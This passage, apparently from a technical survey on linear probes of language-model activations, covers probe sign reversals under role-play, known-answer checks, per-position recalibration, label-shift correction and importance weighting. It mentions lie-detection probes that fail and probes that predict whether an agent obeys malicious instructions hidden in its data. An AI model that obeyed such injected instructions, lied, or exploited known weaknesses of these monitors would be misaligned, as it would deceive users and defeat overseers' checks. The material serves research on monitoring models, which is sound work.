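On the compliance test, every earlier probe but one scored below 0.5, and the exception had its direction reversed on other tests. A score of 0.11 probably means that the probe learned to detect compliance, which usually accompanies truth, not that the model represents the wrong sum as true. The last probe differs from the one above it mainly in its added training examples, in which the true answer disobeys an order, so comparing the two gives good evidence that the choice of training data caused the failure.

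That remedy closely resembles the opposite-day examples, which didn't prevent reversals in Gemma. The results probably differ because von Klinski and colleagues tested characters with a single question and answer, not a long conversation in which the model keeps defending a position. Even for short exchanges, their tests don't cover every hidden cue. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of their tests for such cues, but its AUROC was 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

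A probe can also measure something close to truth that depends on the preceding text. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) trained probes on statements without supporting premises, then added premises. For one probe on Llama 2 7B, a supporting premise raised the average probability the probe assigned to a science statement from 0.50 to 0.78, and a contradicting premise lowered it to 0.24. This is sensible if the probe measures whether a statement is true given what the text has established, but it produces a wrong answer about the world if the conversation has established something false about chakras.

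Context also changed the same probe's scores when it shouldn't have. Replacing the premise with random characters changed the probability about as much as the real premise did. Training with premises present roughly halved this error. In the later layers, scores from an instruction-tuned model also depended more on what the premises asserted than scores from the version without that tuning, so chat models may be especially prone to this problem.

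In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied it unchanged to the answer given after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose for answers that changed from wrong to right, as a truth probe's should. But when the user just asked again, it also rose for wrong answers that the model kept, on 79 of 80 questions. Tran concludes that in this model the score goes with keeping an answer rather than with truth. The pattern held on questions outside the probe's training set, and results from Llama-3-8B gave it some support, but it failed on such questions in four other models. The result is therefore a warning about one probe more than a general account of conversations.

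The role-play and wrong-label explanations are compatible. Gemma's representations may change to suit a role, and the probe may track the answers that suit the role because, in its training data, those answers were also the true ones. The two-sided argument supports the role explanation over a lasting change of belief, but it can't show that the direction ever stood for truth independently of the speaker.

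### A reversal that shows the probe working

For some probes, a change of sign is the correct result. The preference probe discussed earlier, for example, was trained to predict the model's own choices between pairs of tasks, so its score should change when those choices change.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* paired 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, and supplied a reply that carried out each task. With Gemma-3-27B in its usual assistant persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks 4.52 lower on average than the harmless ones. Under a prompt describing an evil character, it scored them 1.15 higher. This reversal would be an error in a harm detector, but it is correct for a preference probe because the evil character prefers harmful tasks.

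The evil character's prompt could have changed the score just by adding different words. The study's text-embedding baseline controls for this. On the same conversations, the baseline's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative, so wording alone doesn't easily explain the reversal. The assistant-trained probe also predicted the character's measured choices, though only weakly (a correlation of +0.24). The assistant's own choices had a correlation of −0.15 with the character's, so a probe that merely repeated the assistant's preferences should have produced a negative correlation.

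The effect is less general than it appears from the headline numbers. For harmful tasks, the difference clearly changed sign only at the end of the supplied reply in Gemma. It moved towards zero without crossing it at the end of the user's message in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen-3.5-122B. The same probe's scores for true and false statements also reversed when Gemma played a liar, but the text-embedding control could reverse there too, so wording could explain that result.

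Whether a reversal counts as a failure therefore depends on the label that someone wants the score to predict:

| Probe and context | Intended label | Verdict on the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality probe after the chakras script | the answer is true | failure |
| Factuality probe after the chakras script | the answer fits the model's current role | correct |
| Preference probe under the evil character | the task is harmless | failure |
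| Preference probe under the evil character | the model would choose this task now | correct |

For each probe, the activations and scores are the same in both rows. Researchers must choose the label before looking at the scores, because otherwise they can mistake almost any reversal for a discovery about the model.

### Checking a probe with known answers

You can catch reversals by inserting questions with known answers at several points in a conversation. For a truth probe, you would write perhaps 20 yes/no questions about the topic, with "Yes" correct for half of them, and score both answers to each. With no conversation, the true answer should score higher for nearly all of them. If it doesn't, there is no baseline to compare with. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test the consciousness conversation on Qwen3 14B because its accuracy on those questions was only 52.2% before the conversation.

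The same questions can then be asked after the opening turns, in the middle and at the end of the conversation. A probe that was guessing on 20 independent questions would score the true answer higher on 15 or more of them only about 2% of the time. Questions on one topic are rarely independent, so a result near 15 out of 20 should be checked with more questions.

The questions should go into copies of the conversation so that they don't influence what follows. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) branches the conversation after each turn. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) does the same with yes/no questions and reuses the stored computation for the shared conversation, so the model processes only each new question.

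The questions must concern the topic under discussion. After the chakras conversation, a check limited to general facts would have shown 95% accuracy and an ample margin, even though all the model's answers about chakras were wrong. Mixing general and on-topic questions can also hide the problem. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.92 and its scores then reverse for the 10% of questions that are on topic, the AUROC over all questions falls only to 0.84.

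It isn't always obvious which questions are on topic. Lampinen and colleagues classed questions about the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model, as general, but accuracy on them fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the script in which the model calls itself a god. A good set of on-topic questions covers what the conversation implies as well as what it discusses. General questions are worth including as a separate group, because a failure on both groups points to a wider problem, such as a change of format. Sturgeon and colleagues found such a failure when they moved a truth probe from plain text to chat messages in Llama-3.3-70B. On statements with known labels, its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 but about 0.5 at layers 24 to 30.

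Other probes need to be tested on different known cases. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for states such as wellbeing and impulsivity by instructing eight models towards one extreme or the other. Over turns 2 to 10, the probes still separated the extremes in the right direction in all 32 combinations of model and state. For interest, the separation fell from 3.2 standard deviations at the first turn to 2.4, so a probe can still order the extremes correctly while becoming less sensitive. For models that carry out tasks in steps, *PAIR* (2026) constructs pairs in which the step that fits the conversation is not the correct one. Each pair contains a fluent but useless step after a sound history and the right step after a corrupted history. A probe that scores the useless step higher is probably tracking coherence.

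Passing the check is evidence only about the positions it tested. The answer to an inserted question is a different kind of token from a word in the middle of a reply, and Lampinen and colleagues note that asking the question may change the role the model is playing. If the probe fails the check, reversing its sign does not easily fix it. After the chakras conversation, a reversed probe would rank answers about chakras correctly but rank general facts wrongly.

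## Correcting thresholds and probabilities at each position

A frozen probe that still ranks texts well at a new position doesn't need new weights. It needs a new rule there for turning its score, s = w·h + b, into a probability or a decision. Five repairs keep w fixed and differ mainly in how many labels they need from the reading position:

| Repair | What replaces s | Labels needed there | Main assumption |
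|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising by position | (s − mean) / spread | none | every position has the same share of positives |
| Base-rate correction | s + change in log prior odds | none, if the base rate is known | each class keeps its distribution of scores |
| New intercept | s + c | about a hundred or more | both classes' scores move by the same amount |
| Platt scaling | a·s + c | somewhat more | the log odds are linear in the score |
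| Isotonic regression | any non-decreasing function of s | hundreds or more | a higher score never means a lower chance |

None of these corrections can fix a probe that ranks tokens badly within a position. Afrin and Shihab prove that a strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties. But using a different map at each position does change how tokens from different positions compare, and a heat map relies on those comparisons. In the earlier example, an offset of 3 at one of two positions lowered the pooled AUROC from 0.92 to 0.77, and subtracting the offset restores it.

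Some positions need no correction, because covariate shift can leave the meaning of every score unchanged. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) construct a case where the inputs shift but the calibration error stays the same. It makes sense, then, to check whether a position needs correction before applying one.

### Standardising scores with unlabelled text

The cheapest repair is to run the probe on a few hundred unlabelled texts and compute the mean m and standard deviation d of its scores at each position:

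standardised score at position t = (s − m_t) / d_t

Subtracting m_t removes an offset shared by both classes, and dividing by d_t removes a change in scale. But m_t also depends on how many of the tokens are positive, so standardising can erase a real signal.

Suppose a probe's scores have not drifted between two positions, so the class means are −1 and +1 at both, but 10% of tokens are positive at the first position and 90% at the second. The mean score is then −0.8 at the first position and +0.8 at the second. Standardising the scores at each position moves both means to 0. A heat map would then be equally bright on average at the two positions, and AUROC over tokens from both would fall from 0.92 to 0.67.

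Computing m_t and d_t only from known negatives avoids this. Harmless texts are often easy to collect, and each needs only one label if all its tokens count as negative.

Percentile thresholds have the same weakness. A threshold at the 90th percentile of each position's scores flags 10% of the tokens there, even if none of them is positive. The share of tokens that a fixed threshold flags also depends on the kind of text. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a probe threshold set to flag 10% of tokens in general text flagged 12.7% in chat instructions and 3.8% in number-heavy answers. The tokens had no labels, so the false-alarm rates are unknown.

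Standardising the activations instead of the scores also requires separate statistics for each position. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) found that one coordinate in Llama-3.1 holds 32% of the variance at content tokens, but not at the token where the model makes its decision, so standardising mattered more at the content tokens.

### Correcting for a known base rate

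If only the base rate has changed, adding a constant to the log odds is an exact repair:

corrected log odds = s + log[π_read/(1−π_read)] − log[π_train/(1−π_train)]

If a probe trained on 50% positives gives a calibrated probability of 0.9, the corrected probability at a position where 1% of tokens are positive is about 8%. The log odds of 0.9 are 2.20, and the log prior odds fall from 0 to −4.60, so the corrected log odds are −2.40.

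Counting tokens gives the same answer. A probability of 0.9 at a 50% base rate means that this score is nine times as common among positives as among negatives. For example, 9% of positives and 1% of negatives might receive it. Of 10,000 tokens at the new position, 100 are positive and 9,900 are negative, so 9 positives and 99 negatives receive the score. Only 8.3% of those 108 tokens are positive. Even an original probability of 0.99 would fall to 0.5.

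The formula requires the distribution of scores within each class to stay the same between positions, and for the Sudoku probes it clearly didn't. The formula also requires the original probabilities to be calibrated. If the probe gave 0.9 when the calibrated probability was 0.8, the correct probability at the new position is 3.9%, about half of what the formula gives.

### Estimating an unknown base rate

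The base rate at a position is often unknown, but under prior shift the unlabelled scores are enough to estimate it. Saerens and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2002, which *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes. It is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm with three steps:

1. Start with a guess q equal to the training base rate.
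2. Correct every token's probability as above, using q as the new base rate.
3. Replace q with the average of the corrected probabilities, and repeat from step 2 until q settles.

Lipton and colleagues' alternative, in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), needs only the probe's yes-or-no decisions. If the probe flags a share T of positives and a share F of negatives at the training position, and a share f of all tokens at the reading position, then

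f = q·T + (1 − q)·F, so q = (f − F) / (T − F)

The probe in the running example flags 84% of positives and 16% of negatives. If it flags 22.8% of the tokens at a new position, the estimated share of positives there is (0.228 − 0.16) / (0.84 − 0.16), or 10%.

A weak probe makes this estimate unstable. An error of 2 percentage points in f shifts q by 3 points when T = 0.84 and F = 0.16, but by 20 points when T = 0.55 and F = 0.45. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) describes the same amplification of small errors in T and F.

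The EM method needs calibrated probabilities. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) notes that it does worse than Lipton and colleagues' method when applied naively. If a probe's average probability is 55% on texts from the training position, where 50% are positive, EM would report a change in the base rate even on more texts from that position. Temperature scaling, which divides the log odds by a constant, can leave this kind of error. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021), adding a bias term to temperature scaling made EM more accurate than Lipton and colleagues' method. With two classes, temperature scaling with a bias term is the same as Platt scaling.

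For token positions, the bigger danger is an offset in the scores. Suppose the true base rate at a position is 10% and all scores there are too high by 0.5. The probe then flags 37% of the tokens, and Lipton and colleagues' formula estimates a base rate of 31%. If we correct the probabilities with that estimate, a token scoring 1 gets a probability of 77% instead of the correct 23%. A large offset can produce an estimate above 100%, which reveals the error, but a moderate one produces a plausible base rate.

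In Afrin and Shihab's experiments with language-model judges, EM's performance depended heavily on the assumption. When they simulated a change in the base rate alone, EM lowered the mean squared error of the probabilities from 0.233 to 0.214, while a correction using the true class ratio lowered it to 0.173. When they moved between real tasks, EM increased the error in 49% of cases and was the only one of their methods to increase it on average.

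Correcting for a shift that hasn't happened can also do damage, so Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting only after detecting a likely shift. They also point out a trade-off when the base rate changes gradually. Pooling neighbouring positions provides more scores for the estimate but mixes positions with different base rates.

### Refitting with labels from the position

With some labels from the reading position, there is no need to work out why the scores moved. The simplest labelled repair is to refit only the intercept:

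p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + c_t))

The fitted intercept c_t is the value that makes the labels most probable. At this value, the average predicted probability equals the observed share of positives. In the Gaussian model, a new base rate and an offset shared by both classes each add a constant to the log odds, so c_t corrects both. An intercept alone can't correct a change in the distance between the classes or in their spread.

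Platt scaling adds a slope:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + c))

In the running example, with spread 1 and equal base rates, the log odds are twice the score. If the spread doubles to 2 while the class means stay at −1 and +1, the log odds become half the score, so a token scoring 2 should get a probability of 73% instead of 98%. Changing the slope a fixes this, but changing the intercept can't, because the original probabilities are now too extreme for scores on both sides of zero.

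Isotonic regression replaces the straight line with any non-decreasing function g. It minimises the sum of (g(s) − y)² over the labelled examples, where s is an example's score and y is its label. The algorithm sorts the examples by score, starts with their labels as the predictions, and averages neighbours wherever the sequence falls, until it no longer does. If the sorted labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the fitted probabilities are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. With so few examples, two positive labels are enough to give the top scores a probability of exactly 1.

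All three need texts that the probe wasn't trained on, because its scores on its own training texts can look far more reliable than they are.

A few labels from where the probe will be used can be more useful than a larger number from elsewhere. When Afrin and Shihab fitted Platt scaling on 24 examples from one task and applied it to another, the mean squared error increased in 34% of cases. It increased in only 12% when they fitted Platt scaling on 16 labels from the new task, and in 9% when they fitted temperature scaling on the same 16 labels. With this few labels, fitting temperature scaling's one parameter was safer than fitting Platt scaling's two. A fifth of the Platt fits on the original task had a slope below 0.01, which gives nearly every example the same probability. They didn't test refitting the intercept alone.

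The choice of calibration method matters less when labels are plentiful. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) calibrated language models' confidence in their code edits and found that replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression or simple binning changed the calibration error by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, argue that one calibration map can't be accurate for two groups of examples that have different error rates at the same score. They were estimating when a safety classifier's verdict is wrong, and they grouped examples by whether the verdict was "safe" or "unsafe". The same argument applies to two token positions. But in their experiments, nearly all the gain came from fitting a separate probe for each group. Adding separate Platt maps after that changed the share of correct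 decisions by less than 0.03 percentage points. Separate maps are therefore most likely to help when the probe is frozen.

### Measuring calibration

Two common measures score each probability p against its label y, which is 1 or 0:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = −average of [ y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p) ]

The Brier score is the mean squared error used above. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A probability of 0.999 for a negative example adds almost 1 to the Brier sum and 6.9 to the log-loss sum, whereas a probability of 0.5 adds 0.25 and 0.69. If isotonic regression assigns a probability of 1 to even one negative example, the log loss is infinite.

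Neither measure can be compared across positions with different base rates. Always predicting the base rate π gives a Brier score of π(1 − π), which is 0.25 at a 50% base rate and about 0.01 at 1%. A probe with a Brier score of 0.05 is therefore very good where the base rate is 50%, but worse than always predicting the base rate where it is 1%.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration more directly. It sorts the predictions into bins, usually ten, and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of positives:

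ECE = sum over bins of (share of examples in the bin) × |share of positives − average probability|

ECE depends on how the bins are drawn, and it is too high on small samples. Chance differences between the average predicted probability and the observed frequency in each bin count as errors, and the absolute value stops them from cancelling across bins. A perfectly calibrated probe would have an average ECE of about 0.10 with 100 examples spread evenly over ten bins, and about 0.03 with 1,000 examples.

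This affects how to read the calibration results of Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They trained linear probes on four language models to recognise correct answers to medical questions, then tested them on questions rewritten in four styles. They fitted the calibration maps on half of a 200-item set and tested them on the other half. The average ECE over the 16 combinations of model and style was:

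| Calibration | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| None | 0.341 |
| Platt scaling | 0.135 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.234 |

The improvement from Platt scaling is too large to be a sampling effect, and the worse result for isotonic regression looks like overfitting, as Mishra and colleagues suggest. They also note that after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations stayed above 0.05, the usual limit for good calibration. That is weak evidence of remaining miscalibration, because with about 100 test examples even a perfect probe could easily exceed that limit. But their thresholds were clearly unstable. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style.

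In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) prefer the Kuiper statistic, which doesn't require bins. With the examples sorted by predicted probability, the statistic is the gap between the highest and lowest running totals of label minus probability. Their version gives more weight to confident predictions.

A score can have a low ECE after recalibration and still be uninformative. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) tested confidence scores for models that describe another model's activations, in a task about secret words. When calibration and test samples were split at random, every calibration method brought ECE close to zero, even for the least informative scores. Calibration was harder when the test used words absent from the calibration set, so calibration data should be split as carefully as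 the data for a transfer table.

### What studies of probes have found

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true and measured the probability the models assigned to "true". Recent probes predict correctness from activations instead. Most are calibrated at a single position, and very few studies measure how calibration changes along a text.

The most direct evidence is from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They split the reasoning of R1-Distill-Llama-8B on mathematics problems into stretches that each end in an intermediate answer. They then trained a small classifier to predict, from the activation at the end of each paragraph, whether the upcoming answer would be correct. ECE was highest at the first paragraph, fell sharply, and reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through the stretch. Accuracy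 followed a different course:

| Distance through the stretch | Accuracy relative to the 79% peak |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14 points lower |
| 50% | 10 points lower |
| 95% | 5 points lower |

The Brier score also kept improving up to the end, because it depends on both calibration and how well the probe tells right answers from wrong ones. A probe halfway through can therefore be calibrated but much worse at telling them apart than a later one. But Zhang and colleagues trained on activations from throughout the stretch, so the result doesn't show that a last-token probe would be calibrated at earlier paragraphs.

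In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes on the tokens of multiple-choice questions to predict which answer Llama-3.1-8B would give after writing out its reasoning. In the first quarter of the question, the predictions were close to random, yet the probes' confidence was slightly higher than at later tokens. Ashok and May conclude that the early-token probes are probably poorly calibrated, though they plot accuracy and confidence without reporting a calibration error. These results don't include a frozen last-token probe's calibration at each earlier token, so anyone who sweeps such a probe across positions has to measure it.

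Studies that change the dataset instead of the position suggest that base rates are part of the problem. Radharapu and colleagues trained linear probes on the last token of language-model judges to predict whether the judge's verdict was right. On held-out data for tasks with a correct answer, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.018 to 0.075 across six models. On RewardBench, where the judges were right more often, ECE rose to between 0.067 and 0.190 because the probes were underconfident. Refitting each probe's intercept might fix much of this, but Radharapu and colleagues didn't try it.

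Zhang and colleagues' probe shows a similar loss of calibration when it is trained on ordinary mathematics problems and applied to harder competition problems. Its AUROC on the competition problems was 0.76, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on them, but its ECE was 0.28, compared with 0.10. In the training data, 77% of the model's intermediate answers to the ordinary problems were correct, compared with 35% for the competition problems.

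A probe can also be well calibrated overall but make serious errors on a subgroup. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a small transformer on the activations of Qwen3 models at successive reasoning steps. At the final step, this probe was well calibrated over all solutions. But for the 8B model, among failed solutions in which a single step had ruined a recoverable attempt, it gave 81% a success probability of at least 0.5. Failed solutions were a minority, so errors on them had little effect on overall calibration.

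The repairs above use only the score, so they treat an activation that resembles the training data and one that doesn't alike if their scores match. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2025) describes a method that also measures how far a learned summary of the activation lies from the training examples. If it is farther away than anything in the calibration data, the method returns equal probabilities for all classes. Schmaltz reports that this is more robust to shifted data than standard calibration. In a sweep, however, the method could return equal probabilities at positions where the activations have drifted in a direction that doesn't affect the probe.

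### How many labels each position needs

The uncertainty in a refitted intercept depends mostly on the number of examples from the rarer class. In the running example, a standard error of 0.3 in the log odds takes roughly:

| Share of positives | Labelled examples | Positives among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 210 | 21 |
| 1% | 1,300 | 13 |

An error of 0.3 in the offset c_t changes a probability near 0.5 by about 7 percentage points. Each example used to fit c_t should come from a different text. If c_t changes smoothly along the sequence, fitting one smooth curve takes fewer labels than fitting every position separately.

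A threshold for a low false-alarm rate needs only negatives, but it can need many of them. The simplest safe choice is to put the threshold at the highest score among m independent negatives. The true false-alarm rate exceeds α only if all m scores missed the top α of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)^m. To keep that probability below 5%, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the condition

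m ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α)

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Independent negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimums, and a threshold set with so few negatives misses many positives. In the running example, the ideal threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate catches 37% of positives, but a threshold set at the highest of 299 negative scores typically catches only about 20%. An alarm that runs at every token needs a much lower false-alarm rate per token, so the last row may be the relevant one.

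Setting the threshold at an ordinary percentile catches more positives but doesn't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) tested this on a watermark detector with 20 random splits into sets of 200 and 800 examples. Thresholds meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate gave rates between 2.4% and 8.6%, even though every split came from the same data.

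Even a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate is reliable only if new negative cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Gao set thresholds for probes that predict whether an AI agent will obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. With 100 negative cases for calibration, a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% on 75 new negative cases. A rate that high would occur about 0.2% of the time if both sets came from the same distribution, so the scores had almost certainly shifted between calibration and test.

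## Reweighting training examples to match another position

When recalibration isn't enough, refitting the probe at the reading position would help, but that requires labels at that position. Importance weighting is meant to avoid the need for these labels by reusing the labelled examples from the training position and giving more weight to those whose activations would be common at the reading position. The only new data it needs are unlabelled activations from the reading position, which take one run of the model per text to collect.

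The method assumes covariate shift, so a given activation must imply the same label probabilities at both positions.

### Turning an average at one position into an average at another

Write r(h) = p_read(h) / p_train(h) for the importance weight of an activation. For any function g,

average of g(h) at the reading position = ∫ g(h) p_read(h) dh = ∫ r(h) g(h) p_train(h) dh = average of r(h)·g(h) at the training position

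The middle step only multiplies and divides by p_train(h). It therefore works only if p_train(h) is above zero wherever p_read(h) is.

Suppose a probe misclassifies 10% of activations of kind A and 40% of kind B. Kind A makes up 80% of activations at the training position and 20% at the reading position. The error rate is then 16% at the training position and 34% at the reading position. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B, and the weighted error on the training examples is

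0.8 × 0.25 × 10% + 0.2 × 4 × 40% = 34%

One can use the weights to estimate a frozen probe's error at a new position without labels from that position. One can also refit the probe by choosing w and b to minimise the weighted sum of the training losses.

The calculation assumes that kind B has the same 40% error rate at both positions. If it doesn't, even perfect weights give the wrong answer. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) reports this problem in tests on real tabular data. Its error guarantee failed once, and how well the guarantee held on each split of the data varied with the size of the change in the labels.

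### Computing the weights

Nobody knows r(h), but the classifier that measures drift by guessing an activation's position can supply an estimate. If c(h) is its probability that h came from the reading position, Bayes' rule gives

r(h) = c(h) / (1 − c(h)) × n_train / n_read

where n_train and n_read are the numbers of activations from each position in the classifier's training set. With equal numbers, an activation that the classifier assigns to the reading position with 80% probability gets a weight of 4. The procedure has five steps:

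1. Train the position classifier on unlabelled activations, using texts that the probe's training set doesn't contain.
2. Run it on each labelled training activation and convert the odds to a weight.
3. Clip any weight above a chosen limit.
4. Refit the probe with the weighted loss and the usual penalty on large weights in w.
5. Compute the effective sample size.

The classifier in the first step needs to be trained on different texts from the probe, because a classifier that had memorised the probe's training activations would give them all weights near zero. It also has to be well calibrated, because a small error in a probability near 1 changes the weight a lot. For example, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, while 0.999 gives 999.

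The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give estimates as precise as the weighted ones. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation*, use the standard formula, which dates from 1965:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all n weights are equal, the effective sample size is n. If one of 100 examples has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, it is about 4.

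Two more checks are easy to run. The weights should average about 1 over the examples at the training position, and the weighted average of any feature there should match its unweighted average at the reading position. The probe's score is a good feature to try. Enabe and Provasi make the first check a hard constraint in their estimator and the second optional.

A weighted estimate has error from wrong weights, which doesn't shrink with more labelled examples, and sampling error, which grows as the weights become more uneven. Capping large weights, known as clipping, reduces the sampling error but makes the weights less accurate.

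### When weighting helps

Weighting is sometimes unnecessary even when the activations have shifted a lot. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proves that, in large samples, unweighted fitting is best if the model has the correct form, and weighting by the density ratios r(h) is best if it does not. A logistic probe has the correct form if some w and b give the true probability of the label at every activation.

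Tian (2024) argues in *Lecture 3* that the true probability minimises the expected log loss at any given activation. A probe that gives the true probability everywhere therefore minimises the average loss over any distribution of activations, including those at both positions. Weighting the training examples wouldn't change this optimum, but it would make the estimate noisier.

When the form is wrong, a linear probe has to make errors somewhere, and the best place to make them depends on where the data lie. Suppose activations have a single coordinate x, which takes three values:

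| x | Chance of a positive label | Share at training position | Share at reading position | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 45% | 10% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 90% | 45% | 45% | 1 |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 45% | 4.5 |

The chance of a positive label at each x is the same at both positions, so this is covariate shift. Most of the data at the training position are at 0 and 1, and an unweighted probe fits a positive slope. Its AUROC is 0.75 at the training position and 0.25 at the reading position. With the weights, the slope becomes negative and AUROC at the reading position rises to 0.75. A probe with both x and x² as inputs could match the probability of a positive label at all three values of x, so with a large sample it would do well at both positions without weights.

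Only testing can show whether a linear probe on real activations has nearly the right form, and the answer may differ between labels. Samples are also rarely large enough for the theory to apply cleanly. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between uniform weights and full density ratios, according to Shimodaira, who selects them using an estimate of the expected loss. One simple compromise is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 changes the weights in the table to 0.47, 1 and 2.1.

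### How quickly a training set shrinks

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out the cost of uneven weights, assuming that the true weights are known. Over the training position, the weights have an average of 1 and an average square that they call d₂, so their variance is d₂ − 1. For one fixed probe and weights no larger than M, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

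error_read ≤ weighted training error + 2M·log(1/δ) / (3n) + √( 2·d₂·log(1/δ) / n )

The square-root term depends on the number of examples n only through n/d₂, which the effective sample size estimates. Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound that grows with d₂, so a better proof can't remove the dependence on d₂ in general.

For Gaussian activations, d₂ has a simple form. Suppose both positions have unit spread in every direction and their means are a distance D apart. Let x be the coordinate along the line between the means, with the training mean at 0. Dividing one density by the other gives

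r = exp(Dx − D²/2)

Its average square over the training position is exp(D²), so

effective sample size ≈ n·exp(−D²)

Here is what happens to 10,000 training examples:

| Distance D | Accuracy of the best position classifier | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 7,800 |
| 1 | 69% | 3,700 |
| 1.5 | 77% | 1,050 |
| 2 | 84% | 180 |
| 3 | 93% | about 1 |

A position classifier with 93% accuracy is therefore a bad sign for weighting, at least if the activations are roughly Gaussian. The effective sample size computed from the actual weights can look better than the one in the table. At D = 3 it would typically be a few dozen, because the examples that would get the largest weights are too rare to appear in a sample of 10,000.

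Activations are hard to reweight because small shifts add up over many coordinates. In the blog post *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, Shalizi (2012) uses two Gaussians whose means differ by 0.05 as an example of distributions that are very similar by any reasonable standard. Their weights have no upper limit, but huge weights occur only where both densities are tiny, and 10,000 examples would keep an effective size of 9,975. If an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates and each shifts by 0.05, the distance D is 0.05 × √4096 = 3.2, and the effective size of the same 10,000 examples falls below one. Correlations between real coordinates could raise or lower the effective size.

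Weights computed from the full activations depend on drift unrelated to the label as much as on any other drift. In the earlier example, a drift of 50 at right angles to w left all of the frozen probe's scores unchanged. These weights would be useless there, because almost no training activation resembles one from the reading position. Reweighting can therefore make a probe fail at a position where it already worked.

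Reweighting also depends on how spread out the activations are at each position. Cortes and colleagues show that for Gaussians, d₂ is finite only if the spread at the training position is more than about 0.71 times the spread at the reading position. In a two-dimensional simulation, weighted learning succeeded when this ratio was 0.75, but at 0.3 the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training examples. If activations become more spread out later in a text, as the measurements of effective dimension suggest, adapting a probe from an early position to a late one may be harder than the reverse.

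In the extreme case, such as a fixed start marker, the position can be determined perfectly from the activation. The two distributions then have no activations in common, so every training example has a true weight of zero and there is no data to refit the probe on. A real classifier outputs small probabilities instead of exact zeros, so the software will still return a probe, but one fitted mostly to the few training activations whose position the classifier predicted with the least confidence.

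The usual response to extreme weights is to cap them (clipping), but this helps only if those weights are wrong. When Cortes and colleagues capped the true weights in their simulation, performance didn't change until they capped the largest 1%, and then it got worse. They had more success when they sorted the examples by weight, divided them into groups, and replaced each weight with its group's average. This took fewer examples than using the original weights.

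### Why weights can lose their effect

Even accurate weights may hardly change a logistic probe if its training classes are linearly separable, that is, if some linear probe classifies every training example correctly. When activations have 4,096 coordinates, any set of up to 4,097 of them is separable whatever their labels are, barring exact coincidences such as duplicates. Many probes are trained on fewer examples than that.

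The loss function shows why. For a correctly classified example with a large margin m (its distance from the threshold in score units), the log loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight r gives

r·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log r))

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as reducing an example's margin by 4.6. On separable data, training without a penalty can always reduce the loss by scaling up w, so the margins keep growing and a fixed 4.6 matters less and less. The direction of w converges to the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which depends on where the examples are, not on their weights.

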